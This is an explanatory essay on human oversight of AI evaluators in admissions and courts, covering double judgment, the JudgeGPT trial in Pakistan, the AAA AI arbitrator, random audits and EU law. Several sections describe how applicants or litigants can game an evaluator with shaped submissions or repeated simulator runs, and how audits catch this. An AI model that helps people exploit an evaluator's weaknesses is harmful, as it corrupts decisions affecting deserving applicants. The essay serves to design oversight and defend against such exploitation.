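An evaluator will still give some wrong verdicts after an institution has tested and strengthened it. People can catch some of these mistakes and use the evaluator to catch some of their own. Which mistakes they find depends on which cases people and the evaluator each judge, and on whose decision is final.

### Appeals, flags and double judgment

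The cheapest arrangement is for the evaluator to decide every case and for people to hear appeals. Appeals correct wrongful rejections, but only for people with the time and knowledge to appeal. In admissions they don't correct wrongful acceptances, because accepted applicants don't appeal. In court, the losing side can appeal a wrong verdict. An interested party would focus on fooling the evaluator, because a favourable decision is usually final, and would use the appeal as a second attempt. If 1,000 weak applicants appealed to readers who wrongly accept 10% of weak files, 100 of them would get in.

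People can instead decide every case while the evaluator flags doubtful decisions, such as the rejection of an applicant whose record closely resembles those of several successful ones. Flags are good at catching slips and inconsistency, but they miss any mistake that the evaluator would also make, and they change nothing if the person who made the decision refuses to reconsider. An applicant has to convince a human reader and then avoid a flag. If every flag means extra paperwork, the readers also have a reason to make decisions that won't be flagged.

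Under double judgment, a person and the evaluator each judge every case without seeing the other's verdict, and a panel settles their disagreements. Virginia Tech's essay scoring comes close to this. The panel gets a chance to correct any mistake that only the person or only the evaluator makes, so someone with a stake in the outcome has to fool both.

The table shows how these arrangements would perform at the invented university, assuming that shaped files fool human readers 30% of the time and that the panel is always right. It covers an ordinary year and a year when 1,000 of the university's 8,000 weak applicants try to game the evaluator and 60% of them succeed.

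| Arrangement | Wrongly accepted, no gaming | Wrongly accepted, 1,000 gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Readers alone | 800 | 1,000 |
| Evaluator decides, panel hears appeals | 320 | 880 |
| Double judgment, unrelated mistakes | 32 | 208 |
| Double judgment, mistakes overlap as much as possible | 320 | 580 |

The true result probably lies between the last two rows, since a polished essay can impress both a person and a program. Flags could at best match double judgment, and would do worse whenever readers ignored them. Double judgment takes a lot of work, however, because people still have to read all 10,000 files. If the readers also reject 10% of deserving applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated to the program's, the panel has to settle about 1,400 disagreements in an ordinary year and 1,800 in a year with gaming.

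### Judges with an assistant in Pakistan

These calculations also assume that people keep judging as they did before the evaluator was introduced. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) studied how judges use an AI tool when they keep the final say, by giving trial judges in Pakistan access to JudgeGPT. This chatbot is built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes before it answers. JudgeGPT assists judges and doesn't grade their decisions, so the trial is only indirect evidence about evaluators.

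The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups. The first group, of 1,197 judges, received the chatbot and six evening lectures on using it for judicial work. The second, of 180, received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and the third, of 182, took the general course without the chatbot. Judges in the first group sent about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 in the second. The first group also used the chatbot more for summarising and improving text, and less for open-ended legal questions, where a chatbot is more likely to invent an answer.

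Court statistics were available only by district and up to the end of 2024, so the researchers compared districts by the share of their judges who had taken the specific course that spring. In the median district, where the share was about 20%, courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year than they would have with no trained judges, a rise of 6.3%. If the whole increase came from the trained judges, each must have resolved about 30% more cases while sending the chatbot roughly five prompts a week. That seems a lot, especially as the trained judges did not report working longer hours and the researchers found no sign that colleagues without access benefited. The estimate held up under several statistical checks, but the true effect may well be smaller.

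It is harder to tell whether the decisions were good. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, and that result did not hold under the strictest checks. An appeal shows only that someone objected, and it will take years to learn how many decisions higher courts overturn. When a language model compared a judge's earlier and later opinions, it rated the later one better in about 59% of comparisons for trained judges and 42% for the judges without the chatbot. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about as often as they agreed with each other. However, the judges had submitted the opinions themselves as part of their courses, so the opinions may not have been typical of their work.

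In the chat logs, judges used nearly 60% of their prompts to ask for information and about a fifth to get help carrying out something they had already decided. In another fifth, they asked the chatbot to do more of the judging, for instance to assess the right outcome or write an order with little input from them. A litigant whose argument changes the chatbot's answer could therefore influence some decisions that a judge signs. Mehmood and colleagues did not test this, but an institution that keeps logs can count the requests for help with judging and examine those cases first.

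### When a fairer prediction leads to a less fair decision

People also interpret a machine's output in light of their own beliefs. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that hiding applicants' sex from an algorithm can make the final human decisions less equal.

In their model, a person estimates how well someone will do, starting from a prior belief and adjusting it after seeing a prediction. Suppose an admissions reader believes that men will score 10 points higher than women on a maths test, when the real gap is 2 points. A prediction that ignores sex gives the reader one average for everybody. The reader moves both estimates up or down by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 10. A prediction that takes sex into account gives separate averages. If the reader gives these a weight *w*, the expected gap becomes

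(1 − w) × 10 + w × 2.

If the reader gives the prediction a weight of 0.75, the gap falls to 4 points. The reader gives it more weight when it rests on more data or when they are less sure of their original belief. If the algorithm made the decision itself, the order would be reversed, with no gap when it ignored sex and a gap of 2 points when it took sex into account.

Gillis and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people predicted test-takers' maths scores from their age, sex and education, with the average score of similar people as a guide. Participants who saw averages that combined men and women predicted higher scores for men overall, although women had scored higher. When participants saw separate averages, the predicted difference between men and women was indistinguishable from zero.

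The researchers describe these results as preliminary, and open prejudice does not seem to explain them. Participants mostly did not rate women below men of the same age and education, but they misjudged how education and age relate to maths scores for each sex. The experiment also used a harmless prediction task, and in a real admissions office the law may forbid predictions that depend on sex. Still, the experiment shows why an institution should test the final decisions for fairness, as well as the evaluator. Deleting words such as "she" from the file the evaluator reads may achieve little if the human reader still sees the applicant's name.

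### An arbitrator that drafts the award

In the United States, the American Arbitration Association lets an AI system write the first draft of some decisions. Arbitration is a procedure in which the parties to a dispute accept a private decision instead of going to court. The association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) took effect in November 2025, and the service began with two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. The association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes the AI arbitrator as not yet suitable for complex or subjective cases.

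Under the rules, both parties must consent to the AI system making a "preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator then reviews and finalises. Filing a claim costs $2,500. The claimant has ten business days to submit evidence and arguments, the respondent has ten to answer, and the claimant has ten more to reply. The system summarises the submissions, and the parties can correct the summaries. It also chooses the human arbitrator from the association's roster, though either party can object.

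The arbitrator reviews the summaries and the parties' comments. The system then analyses the main issues and drafts an award with brief reasons, any part of which the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties see neither the system's analysis nor its draft. Once the arbitrator has signed the award, the parties can ask for corrections of clerical, typographical and calculation errors, but the arbitrator cannot reconsider the decision. Parties can therefore correct the summary if it misstates their case, but they have no way to correct a bad inference in the draft.

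The association claims that the system resolves cases 20–25% faster and at a cost at least 35% lower. Those figures came from early testing and first appeared before the service opened. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the AI arbitrator had issued no awards as of March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* quotes a more ambitious claim from the association, that cases could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a cut of 40% or more. None of these figures measures accuracy. A buyer would want to know how often the drafts match the results experienced arbitrators reach independently, and how often the reviewer notices a wrong draft.

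The weak point of this arrangement is the arbitrator's independence as a reviewer, because they read the evaluator's reasoning before forming a settled view. HSF Kramer's *The AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator* (2025) says the safeguard works only if arbitrators scrutinise the underlying case, and questions how they can do so while still saving time. The association could test their scrutiny by planting errors in a few practice drafts and counting how many its arbitrators find.

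In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (2026) also announced the Resolution Simulator, which lets one party submit its case and receive a simulated decision produced with the same reasoning as the AI arbitrator. Lerner (2026), in *Arbitration*, advises lawyers to organise their submissions "with AI readability in mind" and to test them on the simulator first. This is sensible preparation and may persuade some parties with weak cases to settle, but it also gives parties feedback that makes the evaluator easier to exploit. Limiting the number of simulations for each dispute would preserve most of the benefit and reduce the opportunity to exploit the evaluator through trial and error. Having a human arbitrator read the documents independently would reduce it further.

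### Auditing the accepted files

An institution that relies mainly on the evaluator needs a way to notice when interested parties have learned to fool it. The easiest way is to reread a sample of the cases the evaluator accepted.

In an ordinary year, the university's evaluator accepts 2,120 files, 320 of them (15%) wrongly. Suppose 1,000 weak applicants try to game it the next year and 600 succeed. The evaluator also wrongly accepts 4% of the other 7,000 weak files, or 280. It now accepts 2,680 files, 880 of them (33%) wrongly. If the expert panel rereads 100 randomly chosen accepted files each year, it should find about 15 errors in the first year and 33 in the second.

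These counts vary by chance, usually between 8 and 22 in the ordinary year and between 24 and 42 in the year with gaming. If the university investigates whenever it finds 24 errors or more, it will investigate needlessly in one or two ordinary years out of a hundred, and miss gaming on this scale about as rarely.

Gaming on a smaller scale is much harder to detect. If only 200 applicants game the evaluator, with the same success rate, about 19% of the accepted files are wrong. The university would have to reread about 500 files, rather than 100, to reliably distinguish that from 15%.

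The sample must be random because files that fool the evaluator get high scores. Many institutions check only borderline cases, where the evaluator was least certain. A file that games the evaluator may score far above the pass mark, so this kind of check could miss most such files. Complaints won't reveal them either, since nobody complains about an undeserved acceptance. In a random sample, every accepted file is equally likely to be selected whatever its score, so applicants cannot avoid the audit by aiming for a particular score. The university can still reread extra borderline files, as long as it leaves them out of the error rate or weights them correctly.

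The people who reread the files must not know the evaluator's verdict, because they may defer to it. If seeing the word "accepted" led them to overlook half the errors, they would find about 16 in the year with gaming, and the university would conclude that nothing had changed. Even with the verdict removed from the page, readers can infer it if they know that every file in the pile was accepted, so the university should mix in some rejected files. Adding 100 would keep readers from guessing the verdict, but it wouldn't measure wrongful rejections precisely. In the example, 200 of the 7,880 rejected applicants deserved a place, so 100 rejected files would contain only two or three errors.

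The quality of the rereading also matters. Ordinary readers who wrongly reject 10% of deserving applicants, and are fooled by weak files at the rates in the table, would report about 22 errors in the ordinary year and 32 in the year with gaming. The difference between the two years shrinks from 18 to 10, so a single audit could easily mislead. Having the expert panel read 100 files carefully is better than having ordinary readers skim a few hundred.

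A university with a fixed pass mark would get a warning with even less effort, because its shortlist would grow from 2,120 names to 2,680. But if it has a fixed number of places and raises the mark to fit, the shortlist stays the same length even as gamed files displace deserving applicants.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties, apart from outright bans, on systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists such systems, including those intended to decide admission to education at any level and those that evaluate what students have learned. It also lists systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and systems that do similar work in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. Because the judicial entry covers systems that assist a judge, a court cannot avoid the classification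 just by leaving the final decision to a person.

The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, including those that detect departures from earlier patterns of decision-making without replacing the human assessment. An evaluator that only flags unusual rulings might qualify. The exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals, and an evaluator of applicants may well do that.

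Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. A reviewer with two minutes per file would struggle to do this. An institution would have better evidence of oversight if it counted how often its reviewers overturn wrong verdicts than if it only recorded their signatures.

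Article 15 of the EU AI Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires providers to state how accurate the system is and to protect it against unauthorised third parties who try to exploit its weaknesses, including with inputs designed to make it err. It is less clear how this applies to an applicant who submits a truthful but cleverly rewritten essay, since the applicant is authorised to submit one. A provider might comply by reporting accuracy only on ordinary files. Buyers should therefore use the contract to require error rates on files written to exploit the system, because the law may not require them.

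These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before then. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, including those for admissions and courts, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products. Systems on the market before the new date are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must eventually comply, by August 2030 according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A public university could therefore use an old evaluator for years before the evaluator has to meet the Act's standards.

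Other rights do not depend on that timetable. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Where it allows such decisions, the person can usually demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score. An evaluator's output may therefore count as an automated decision even if it is called a recommendation.

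The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of how a high-risk system contributed to a decision that significantly affects them. The explanation an evaluator generates may be unreliable, so before an institution passes it on, a person should check that the reasons match the case file and be prepared to defend them.

### Whether the judge has to be human

Some critics object to machine judgment however accurate it becomes. They argue that a court's authority depends on more than getting the right answer, and that someone who loses their liberty or their home is entitled to have the case decided by a person who has listened, can understand what the loss means and will answer for the decision. A litigant who lost to a perfectly accurate machine could accept that the result was correct and still complain that no person had judged the case.

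In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report), practising lawyer Omer Er warns that a losing party might ask a court to set aside an award by arguing that the arbitrator improperly delegated the power to decide. He also worries that a system trained on past awards could suppress legal arguments that those awards never considered. According to Bloomberg Government, *LaPaglia v. Valve* was the first court case about whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has outsourced the job.

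One reply is that the argument compares machines with an ideal judge many people never get. Pakistan had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024 and has fewer than two judges per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 22 in the European Union. A litigant who waits years for a hurried hearing doesn't get much human attention either. Wrong decisions are also a failure of respect, and a person jailed by mistake may not feel better because the judge was human. In the running example, using only human readers would lead to 480 more wrong acceptances in an ordinary year.

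Another reply is that the parties may have consented. Two building firms that want a quick, cheap decision can reasonably agree to let a machine make it, just as they can agree to toss a coin. This justification is weaker when one side has little choice, as when a company writes the agreement into its standard contract, and it doesn't apply to a criminal defendant, who never agreed to be judged by anyone.

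Accountability is harder to settle. The institution that chooses an evaluator can take responsibility for it, pay compensation and replace it, which is more than most people can get from a judge who made an honest mistake. But the person affected by a decision usually wants someone who can reconsider it, and the institution cannot offer that if it no longer employs anyone able to judge the case.

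These replies seem strong for commercial disputes and weaker for criminal courts, where the state uses force against people who have not consented. Even in criminal courts, the argument from legitimacy is a reason to have a person judge the case, and signing a machine's draft is not judging it. Double judgment comes much closer to meeting this concern, because a person reads every file and reaches a verdict alone. If that verdict can change only after a human panel has heard the case, the institution can use the evaluator to catch mistakes without giving it the authority to decide.
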